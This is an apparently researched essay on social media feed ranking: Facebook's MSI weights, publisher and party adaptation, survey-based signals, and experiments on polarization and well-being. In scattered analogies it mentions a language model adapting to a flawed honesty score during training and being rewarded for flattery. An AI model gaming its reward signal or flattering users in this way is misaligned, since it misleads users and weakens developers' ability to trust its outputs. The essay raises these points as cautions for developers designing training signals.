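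Some weights had little to do with how meaningful an interaction was. Merrill and Oremus found that Facebook tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. Live video could count for up to 600 times as much as other posts, which helped several low-quality videos spread very quickly. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook capped that multiplier at 60.

The scores also had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist found in 2019 that a few scored as high as a billion. Facebook usually penalized a suspect post by halving its score, which still left a post with a billion points at the top of the feed. A developer who cuts a chatbot's reward by a fixed percentage for dishonesty would have the same problem if nothing limited the rest of the reward.

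### Publishers and parties adapt

The metric also changed what people posted. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed article titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. News videos and articles about animals or self-care did poorly. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

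Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's analysis that November supported him. Links to BuzzFeed received more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and the same pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and sites. The analysis did not establish that negative comments caused the clicks. A 2019 report from outside the company found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had gained since the change and that angry reactions dominated many pages (summarized in Nieman Lab, 2021).

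Political parties described the adaptation most directly. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had gone from 50% negative posts to 80% because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. These are self-reports, and parties that had become more negative had a reason to blame the algorithm. Still, the accounts came from several countries and are consistent with MSI's weights. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, before MSI existed.

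Others pushed posts up the feed with less effort, by writing very short comments. Until Facebook stopped counting single-character comments in 2020, a comment with only a full stop was worth 15 likes.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied to Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which were older than the company. This is surely true, but the employees had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding that claim when he said that people find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to track them down. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in ranking. She also said the company had tested several versions before launch.

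Such tests could not have measured the adaptation, because when a political party makes its posts more negative, both the users with the new ranking and the comparison group see them. Everyone's feed can then get worse while the difference between the groups stays at zero. Facebook learned about the shift largely because publishers and parties complained. When a language model adapts to a flawed honesty score during training, nobody complains, so developers have to look for the change in the model's answers.

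### Removing comments and shares from the ranking

Some repairs took engagement out of the formula. One part of MSI, which staff called "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshares. Removing this term reduced the spread of false content in early tests, and in the spring of 2020 the company removed it for political and health posts.

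Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook remove the term more widely. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing this, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was therefore judging repairs to MSI by their effect on MSI. A change that stopped rewarding angry comments would probably reduce the number of comments, and so would look like a loss.

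In a leaked proposal, Facebook staff also gave a practical reason for extending the removal to all posts in countries they considered at risk of violence. The model that identified political posts missed many of them there, so dropping the downstream term only for posts identified as political would leave it in place for the rest.

Fixing one part of a metric can also shift the problem to another part. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but left the weight of a comment high. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay suggests that this may have favored posts written to start arguments, though the leaked documents don't show whether it did.

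In August 2021 Facebook announced that it would put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. It removed all the weight on those predictions, according to a later internal document quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*. When the company then tested a stronger demotion of political content, engagement with CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60% while less trustworthy outlets gained, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. User complaints about misinformation rose, and Zuckerberg ended the program by the end of June 2022.

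### Worth your time, good for the world

Other repairs added information that engagement did not contain. Facebook asked users whether a post was "worth your time" and trained a model to predict the answers. When it used these predictions to rank political content in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, a directory of the leaked files by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a launch document titled "Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time", which suggests that the model relied on engagement data. That need not be a flaw, because a model trained to match survey answers can learn that many angry comments predict a "no", whereas MSI counted every long comment as a gain.

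The result is encouraging because nobody had asked users to spot misinformation. But 15 days is too short to tell whether publishers would learn to write posts that scored well on the new prediction. Facebook evidently found the approach useful. In a 2023 update to *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), it said it was continuing to move political posts away from engagement ranking and towards survey-based signals. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still lists the chance that a user will comment among its predictions for the feed in general, alongside "worth your time".

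In 2020 Facebook also began asking users whether a post was "good for the world". Unlike a question about their own time, this prompts users to consider effects on other people. Facebook found that posts with very high reach were more likely than average to be rated "bad for the world". It trained a model on the answers and used it to demote posts that users were likely to rate that way. The first version suppressed objectionable content but also reduced how often people opened the app, so Facebook deployed a weaker one.

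Citing Cunningham's own writing, Cunningham and colleagues report a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose this question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* offers a motive, arguing that platforms want less controversial content but are criticized when they judge it themselves, so they look for proxies that correlate with it and prefer to justify demotions by what users want. The claim is plausible and fits an internal description of the question as meant to support models that would demote posts, but it is still a claim about motives by people who have left the company.

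If the claim is true, the survey was weaker evidence than it appeared. When a company tries many survey wordings and keeps the one whose results agree with its misinformation classifier, that agreement is no longer good evidence that the classifier is right. A developer could make the same mistake by changing a judge model's prompt until its honesty scores match those of an existing lie detector, and both might then miss the same lies.

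### Removing the quality corrections

For two years, Facebook removed quality terms from the ranking for some users, in a test staff called the "minimal integrity holdout". These users saw more misinformation, low-quality posts and shocking content, and they were more active at first but less active in the end. The test is the best public evidence on whether quality terms eventually make up for the engagement they lose at first.

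The drop in app openings seen before the "good for the world" model was weakened might also have reversed with time, but it might not have. Penalties for clickbait and for pages built to carry ads had the biggest effect in the holdout, and both kinds of content disappoint the people who click on them. Cunningham separates such low-quality content from sensitive content, such as partisan or hateful posts, which tends to keep users coming back. If he is right, a company that tracks retention for long enough will find a reason to remove clickbait, but not a false story that its readers enjoy. An invented reference in a chatbot's answer is like clickbait, because users who look for the source discover that it doesn't exist. Flattery is more like the enjoyable false story, and even a two-year retention test might favor it.

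Facebook did not stay committed to its quality corrections after the two-year result. In January 2025, Zuckerberg said the company was removing or scaling back automated systems that limit the spread of false information. According to a ProPublica report quoted in *Facebook Boosts Viral Content as It Drops Fact-Checking* (Werdmuller, 2025), the company was also revamping a program that pays creators bonuses based on views and engagement.

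## Asking users about single items

Facebook's "worth your time" question is an item-level survey, which asks a user about one specific post or video they have just seen. Judged by published results, these surveys have been the most successful replacement for engagement. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used them, and Cunningham and colleagues named their wider use as one of the two most promising near-term steps.

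Surveys have an advantage over likes and complaints because the platform decides whom to ask and about which item. A small share of users produces most of the likes, and an organized group can flood a dislike button, as viewers did with YouTube's year-in-review video. Such a group can't flood a random survey in the same way because its members don't know when the survey will appear.

### One question on Facebook Reels

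In January 2026 Meta explained how it had added a survey to the ranking of Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta receives thousands of answers a day. It weights them to correct for how it draws the sample and for the people who don't respond.

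Engineers convert each answer to yes or no and train a small model to predict it, much as YouTube did with its star ratings. The small model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of what the user will do. The main model has learned from far more data than a survey could supply, so the small one mostly has to learn which combinations of predicted behavior go with a "yes". The value function then uses the small model's estimate to give videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and move those with a low one down. Meta also uses the estimates at an earlier stage, to find more candidates that fit a user's interests.

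Before the survey, Facebook guessed people's interests with rules based on their behavior. When those rules marked a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this share, called precision, to 63.2%. Recall, the share of matching videos that the method finds, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy, the share of all yes-or-no guesses that were right, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

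Together these figures imply that about 393 of every 1,000 videos were matches, meaning that users gave a positive answer. The old rules would have picked about 370 videos, and about 178 of those would have been correct. The new model would have picked about 411, with about 260 correct. Guessing "no match" every time would have given the right answer for about 607 of the 1,000 videos, slightly more than the old rules did. The new model is a real improvement on a poor baseline, but it still misjudges more than a quarter of videos.

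In a live test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports that users saw more niche videos and fewer generically popular ones, and that retention improved, though its post gives no figure for retention. The system was trained to raise ratings, so the increase in engagement is more informative than the change in ratings. It is also harder to interpret, because the post doesn't define "total user engagement" or give the test's length.

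A survey is a good way to find out whether a video about restoring old tractors matches a viewer's interests, because the viewer knows this best. But the viewer's answer, like answers to YouTube's satisfaction survey, would not show whether the video's advice about brakes is correct. A chatbot's thumbs-up button has the same limitation, and it also records only the opinions of people who choose to press it.

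### Few answers, and from unusual people

Survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The system asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those requests get a response, which gives fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. If engineers train a single model on clicks and answers together, the clicks outweigh the answers. Li and colleagues therefore train a small separate branch on the answers, keep clicks from influencing it, and use it to nudge the main ranking towards videos that people call satisfying.

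*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok corrects for differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't. A second model estimates how likely each user is to answer, and TikTok divides each answer's weight in training by that probability.

Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 keen users and 1,000 reluctant ones about a video. Half of the keen users answer, and 400 of those 500 liked it. Only 50 of the reluctant users answer, and 20 of them liked it. The raw result is 420 out of 550, or 76%. The correction counts each keen user's answer as 2 and each reluctant user's as 20, so the share who liked the video is (400 × 2 + 20 × 20) / 2,000, or 60%.

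The correction helped most in the quarter of cases where users were least likely to answer. In these cases, Yu and colleagues found that the model gave a video the user disliked a higher score than one the user did not dislike 85.5% of the time, up from 71% before the correction. Guessing would give 50%. But they could check the correction only against people who answered. If annoyed users skip the survey more often than otherwise similar users who are content, the corrected figure is still too high. They also acknowledge that some people may answer at random.

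When a survey appears can also bias its results. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it never asks about videos that people swipe away immediately. That makes sense if the aim is to collect considered opinions, but it leaves out many of the clearest failures.

### Asking whether users will come back

Another team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Retentive Relevance*) asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they ran separate surveys with the interest question (58,872 answers) and with "Was this video worth your time?" (76,263 answers). The surveys appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped.

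The team then tried to predict whether each person would come back the next day. A model that used facts about the video and the user, plus the user's activity on the same day and over the past 28 days, was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised accuracy to 83.0%. Adding the "worth your time" answer left it at 78.0%, and adding the interest answer raised it to 78.2%, too small an increase to distinguish from chance.

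Five percentage points is a large gain from one question about one video, and the answer probably reflects the person as much as the video. Someone who plans to delete the app will say "very unlikely" even after a good video. The answer can therefore predict who returns without identifying which videos bring people back, and only a live test can identify those videos.

For the live test, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the answers and changed each video's score by the following rule, where *p* is the predicted probability of a positive answer:

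- if *p* is above 0.76, add a fixed boost *α*;
- if *p* is below 0.38, subtract *β* × (0.38 − *p*);
- otherwise, leave the score alone.

With *β* = 0.5, for example, a video with *p* = 0.18 loses 0.10 points and one with *p* = 0.30 loses 0.04. The boost is the same at 0.80 as at 0.99, so a creator who has learned to score well with the model gains nothing by raising *p* further. This limits how strongly the system optimizes for its proxy. A developer could treat an honesty score the same way, giving an answer a fixed reward for clearing a threshold so that training doesn't favor ever-higher scores.

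Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. That is about three extra sessions in 10,000, and barely distinguishable from no change. Complaints changed much more. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. (Bakhshi and colleagues label these changes as percentage points, but relative changes make more sense for a count such as sessions.)

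In 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the measure as a way to focus on long-term value. In the version published in May 2026, they acknowledge that next-day data and a 14-day test do not establish longer-term effects on value. This caution is justified because Facebook's removal of quality terms and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos both had effects that later reversed.

The interest survey could have improved retention on Reels, as claimed, even though interest answers did not predict return. One person's opinion of one video reveals little about whether they will return the next day, but slightly better matches throughout a feed could make many people slightly more likely to return.

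### Wording and weak predictions

Bakhshi and colleagues' comparison also shows how much the wording of a question matters. People's average answers to the three questions about the same feed were fairly similar (answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with interest), yet only one question helped predict return. Participants at the workshop had also found that answers were sensitive to wording. According to Cunningham and colleagues, "Does this post make you angry?" often gets significantly different answers from a question about whether the post would make other people angry. The choice between these questions will therefore change the feed a platform builds if it ranks by the answers.

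Workshop participants considered "worth your time" a low bar, which adds to the usual bunching of answers at 4 and 5. The interest question may do better because its options run from "not at all" to "a great deal", with "a moderate amount" in the middle, so a lukewarm viewer can choose a low mark without calling the video bad. On Reels, 39% of answers were positive, which suggests either that people used the lower marks or that Meta counted only the highest ones as a "yes".

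Predictions of users' answers are weak even when the question is good. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and answers. At that level, a model comparing two videos would put them in the right order about 56% of the time, if predictions and answers both follow bell curves. Several platforms also found that the same model did better on some subjects than on others, for example on cats than on politics. Such errors do little harm in a video feed, because a bad recommendation wastes only a few seconds of the viewer's time. But a single false answer from a language model about the dose of a medicine can do harm, so a signal that helps only on average would be a poor safeguard.

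### What Twitter users said they wanted

Company tests seldom examine what happens when people's stated wishes differ from their behavior. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied this on Twitter from outside the company. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed.

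Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions it expressed, what it made them feel, whether it was political, whether it attacked their political opponents, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not pick out comparisons just because they looked striking.

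The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. People felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection.

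Participants rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. On political content, then, engagement and stated preference conflicted.

Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed built from stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Users therefore saw more agreement with their views, while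 the share of tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same.

The researchers reduced this side effect with a small change to how they ranked tweets with equal scores, which were common. They had broken these ties at random. When they instead favored tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see a larger share of tweets from their own side. The researchers had to add this judgment about what is good for public debate because the users' preferences did not include it.

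The simulated feed had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. Civil posts from political opponents may have been scarce in that pool, and a platform with millions of posts might find more of them. The simulation also used people's actual answers, while a platform would have to rely on weak predictions. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. These limits make it hard to predict how a real feed would change, but they do not explain the gap between what the algorithm chose and what people said they wanted.

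Later evidence from X supports this. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a 2026 study of 715 American users, which found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with users' reported values. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that this was no longer true. He said predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts that provoke people into responding), and that X had since multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts from friends.

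### Which questions survive

In the companies' published tests, by contrast, people's answers and the companies' own numbers improved together.

| Source | What users were asked | Change in answers | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook Reels) | Does the video match your interests? | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Engagement +5.2% |
| Li and colleagues (Kuaishou, two settings) | Are you satisfied with it? | "Satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% and −1.1% | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5%, seven-day retention measure +0.04% in both |
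| Yu and colleagues (TikTok) | Did you like it? Is it appropriate? | "Inappropriate" −2.06% | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues (a Meta platform) | Will you return for more like it? | Not reported | Sessions +0.03%, reported content −1.36% |

Survey answers may correlate with retention because people return to feeds they like, or because companies keep, and write about, the questions for which the correlation happens to hold. Good evidence supports the second explanation. Several workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but others did not, depending on the wording of the question and how the platform defined retention.

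Teams validate survey questions in ways that favor those whose answers track engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question to predict whether users would return. Li and colleagues checked theirs by confirming that people engaged more with videos they called satisfying, and Yu and colleagues cite a strong correlation between the share of "like" answers and the number of daily users. These are sensible checks for random noise. But a question that identified videos people watch and regret would do badly on Li and colleagues' test, even though finding such videos is the reason to ask.

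A company can keep using a survey question but lower its weight until it no longer reduces how often people open the app. The clearest case is the "bad for the world" model, which Facebook weakened because people were opening the app less often (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*). The second version demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, the number of sessions no longer fell, and Facebook approved the change. A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that Facebook never made a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent.

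Selection also tends to exaggerate small benefits. If a company tested each of 20 useless questions at the usual 5% significance level, it would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one that seemed to raise retention. Nothing suggests that Meta did this, but the rise in sessions that Bakhshi and colleagues report is close enough to zero that luck could plausibly explain it. The fall in reported content, 1.36% with a margin of error of 0.11, is far too large to be explained by luck.

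Much of the evidence still holds despite this argument. The tests used random assignment, so the larger improvements probably came from the ranking changes, whatever the company's reasons for publishing the results. The Reels results also show that a few thousand answers a day can improve a system that serves many millions of people. And selection doesn't prove that satisfaction and retention often conflict, since nobody outside the companies knows how many questions failed.

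Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that putting users at the center can "resolve longstanding trade-offs between growth and responsibility". This conclusion is weak because their evidence comes from a case with no visible trade-off, which cannot show what a company would do when the trade-off is large. Chatbot developers would likewise be selecting cases without a trade-off if they kept only the honesty measures that did not lower user ratings.

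Platforms can also keep a survey out of the ranking and use it to check other changes. Pinterest uses surveys to evaluate new models before launch, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. In 2022 Facebook added a prediction of users' negative feedback, such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post, to its ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. The rise in ratings is stronger evidence than a similar rise on Reels, because the new prediction had not been trained on those ratings. A company could still ignore the survey, but it would know what its users thought of the change.

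## Well-being and polarization as targets

Item-level surveys measure what people think of one post or video. Many critics of social media worry that months of use make people unhappy or make them hate their political opponents. Measuring those effects requires a user-level survey, which asks about someone's overall experience, attitudes or well-being. In 2023, for example, YouTube asked viewers which problems they had noticed on their homepage that day, such as too many clickbait videos. Meta has asked users of Facebook and Instagram whether they had experienced bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. The World Health Organization's well-being index is broader and covers how often in the past two weeks people have felt cheerful, felt calm or woken up rested.

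Ranking changes can often shift answers about specific experiences, but they seldom have much effect on broad measures such as well-being and polarization. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect on such outcomes below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Facebook's switch to meaningful social interactions, for example, made no detectable difference to well-being. Even answers to questions about the company itself, such as whether Facebook "cares about you", rarely changed enough to measure. An internal Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

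### How many people a small effect requires

Suppose researchers give two groups of *n* people different feeds and compare their average well-being at the end. Chance alone makes the averages differ, with a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect *d* if it is about 2.8 times that standard error. Setting *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

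*n* ≈ 16/*d*².

Detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations therefore requires 64 people per group. An effect of 0.05 requires 6,400 per group, and an effect of 0.03 requires nearly 18,000 per group, or about 36,000 in all.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by also surveying everyone before the experiment. People who are cheerful before it tend to be cheerful after it, so much of the variation in the final answers has nothing to do with the feed. If a person's first and last answers correlate at *r*, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, about 6,400 people per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.03. Researchers also have to recruit extra people to make up for dropout, twice as many if half the participants never return for the last survey.

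Well-being is harder to train on than clicks. Every item a platform shows produces either a click or no click, but a well-being survey produces one answer per person every few weeks or months, and that answer isn't tied to any item. Someone who views 150 posts a day has seen 13,500 after three months, and a researcher can't tell from a single answer about their mood which of those posts mattered. A company can use well-being to judge a long holdout comparison if the groups are large enough, but training a ranking model to predict how one post will change a person's well-being is close to impossible.

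### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Outside researchers have nevertheless tried to build feeds that improve such outcomes. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings simultaneously on Facebook, X and Reddit. Three came from a competition judged by experts, and the core team chose the other two. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted posts before they appeared and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so the delay was the same with or without reranking.

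The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning the US presidential election. The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. They took one survey when they joined, and the researchers invited them to take two more, just before the election and just before the inauguration.

Effects in the table are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those significant at the 5% level. A negative number means less polarization in the third column but a worse experience in the fourth.

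| Ranking | What it did | Polarization | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that classifiers scored as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of either party | −0.020 | −0.064* |
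| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The polarization index combines a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards each party's voters from 0 to 100, with questions about how comfortable they are having friends from each party. The average gap between the two thermometer ratings was about 40 degrees, and the new rankings narrowed it by 1.5 degrees, or less than 4%. That change on its own is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth.

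The evidence that people's experience got worse is stronger than the evidence that polarization fell. The experience index measures whether people had felt a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. If the rankings had no effect, chance would produce changes as large as those observed about one time in 40 for polarization and less than one time in 300 for the experience index. The researchers had registered ten primary outcomes in advance, so a one-in-40 result for one of them is not very surprising. Still, the polarization finding has some support because most of the rankings were designed to reduce polarization and all five estimates show a decrease.

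Add News reduced polarization the most but also had the worst effect on users' experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often upsetting, that posts which contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant, and that the rankings may have pushed out posts that users valued. The team also had little chance to test its rankings on users beforehand, as a company would. A platform that adopted Add News to reduce hostility would have to accept more complaints, and a single "social good" score would hide that tradeoff.

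Well-being did not change measurably. The estimated effect was −0.003 with a standard error of 0.019, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.03. The study could have missed an effect on well-being as large as the one on polarization.

Effects on time spent were mixed. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The extension covered only desktop browsers, where participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X, so the changes amount to roughly −7% on Facebook, −11% on Reddit and +11% on X. The combined estimates are nearly identical to those for the two rankings that only reordered posts, which suggests that the other three contributed little to them. Diverse Approval, for instance, reduced time on X by half a minute a day. The claim in the paper's subtitle of less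 polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement" holds for X under four of the five rankings, but probably not for Facebook, given the 7% drop.

The study also shows how hard such data is to collect. The researchers contacted over 250,000 people, spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, and for a few weeks used up most of the participants the market research industry could supply. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey. Over the whole experiment, participants completed about 26,000 surveys, while the extension recorded 196 million items that users saw and 84 million likes, shares and other actions.

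*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post about its results, gives three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these rankings. The experiment could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarized users would also share posts that are less polarizing, and journalists and politicians might change what they write in order to rank well.

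The third reason could work against the rankings too. Facebook's experience shows that publishers adapt to whatever a formula rewards, even if its designers meant to reward something else. The team had planned to reward "nuance", but dropped that classifier after finding that it mostly responded to the length of a comment. On a live platform, people could have discovered this and written longer comments.

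### A week with fewer hostile posts

A shorter experiment found a similar effect by targeting a narrower kind of content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a desktop computer in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants saw.

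After three days of normal use, the researchers changed some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment they moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other they added more hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The result is more convincing because the effect appeared in both directions, though both confidence intervals come close to zero.

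Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys inside the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale and almost 4 points less sadness. These differences were gone when the researchers asked about emotions the day after the experiment, so a user-level survey at the end of the week would have missed an effect that people felt while they scrolled. The experiment found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but it was too small to rule out changes that would matter to a company.

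Stray and colleagues take the similarity between 2.1 and 1.5 degrees as a sign that this research is starting to replicate, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the Challenge measured the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, which also shrinks when they cool towards their own side. The change in the Challenge came partly from such cooling and partly from warming towards the other party, and neither part was significant by itself.

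### Two readings of the null results

The largest experiments on whether changing people's feeds reduces polarization found no effect. During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for about three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports on 23,377 Facebook users. For some, Facebook lowered the rank of everything from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. The share of such content fell from about 54% to 36%, and these users also saw less uncivil language. None of the eight measures of political attitudes, which included polarization and belief in false claims, changed.

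The chronological-feed test that cut time spent on Facebook and Instagram belonged to the same series. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports large changes in what participants saw. Political and untrustworthy content increased on both platforms and uncivil content decreased on Facebook, but the researchers found little sign that political attitudes changed. Experiments that removed reshared posts or political advertising did not reduce polarization either.

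One reading is that feeds have little influence on such outcomes. People also form their political views from family, work, television and decades of earlier experience, and posts about politics made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. Even a well-designed three-month change to part of a feed would then do little. On this reading, a platform that trained for lower polarization would be optimizing for random variation.

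The other reading is that experiments on individuals can't detect the effects that matter. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. That limit is tight by the standards of social science, but it is four times the effect the Challenge reported. A small average effect can still involve many people. If a whole population shifts by 0.03 standard deviations, about 1.2% of people cross the old average. Among Facebook's 231 million monthly US users in 2020, that would be nearly 3 million people.

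Averages can also hide effects on a minority, including harm. If a change to the feed improves well-being by 0.2 standard deviations for a tenth of users and does nothing for the rest, the average rises by 0.02. Detecting that rise takes 40,000 people per group, while 400 per group would be enough if researchers knew whom to survey. Diet videos may be harmless to most viewers and dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. For this reason, some YouTube researchers studied the 5% of users who saw the most "unhealthy" content rather than studying the average user.

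Some effects, such as parties and publishers adapting their posts to a ranking, don't appear in a comparison between individuals. A feed may also have affected users before the experiment began. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes a 2023 experiment with 4,965 X users in which the algorithmic feed changed political views, and the change persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, the researchers suspected that this persistence explains Meta's results, since turning an algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier effects. But Stray and colleagues note that even this experiment found no change in hostility between the parties.

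The experiments are good evidence against large, fast effects from the changes they tested. They are much weaker evidence about slow effects, effects on a minority of users, or the effects of changing everyone's feed at once. For training, it hardly matters whether an effect is absent or just undetected, because a company can't optimize an outcome if it can't tell after three months whether a change improved it.

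### Narrow questions

Workshop participants had more success targeting specific experiences. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works." Companies have reduced how often teenagers receive unwanted contact from strangers, while general well-being did not change. Unwanted contact has a cause that a platform controls, such as who can message whom, and teenagers can remember whether it happened last week. Well-being also depends on sleep, money, school and friends, which a product team does not control.

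An internal Instagram study found that hiding like counts on posts reduced reports of negative social comparison (feeling worse after comparing oneself with others) by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

We should expect this null result even if hiding likes helps. Suppose one user in ten suffers from negative comparison, and it lowers their well-being by 0.3 standard deviations. Reducing negative comparison by 2% would spare one user in 500, which would raise average well-being by 0.0006 standard deviations. By the formula above, detecting that would take about 44 million people per group. If the 2% means two percentage points, it would still take more than 400,000 per group.

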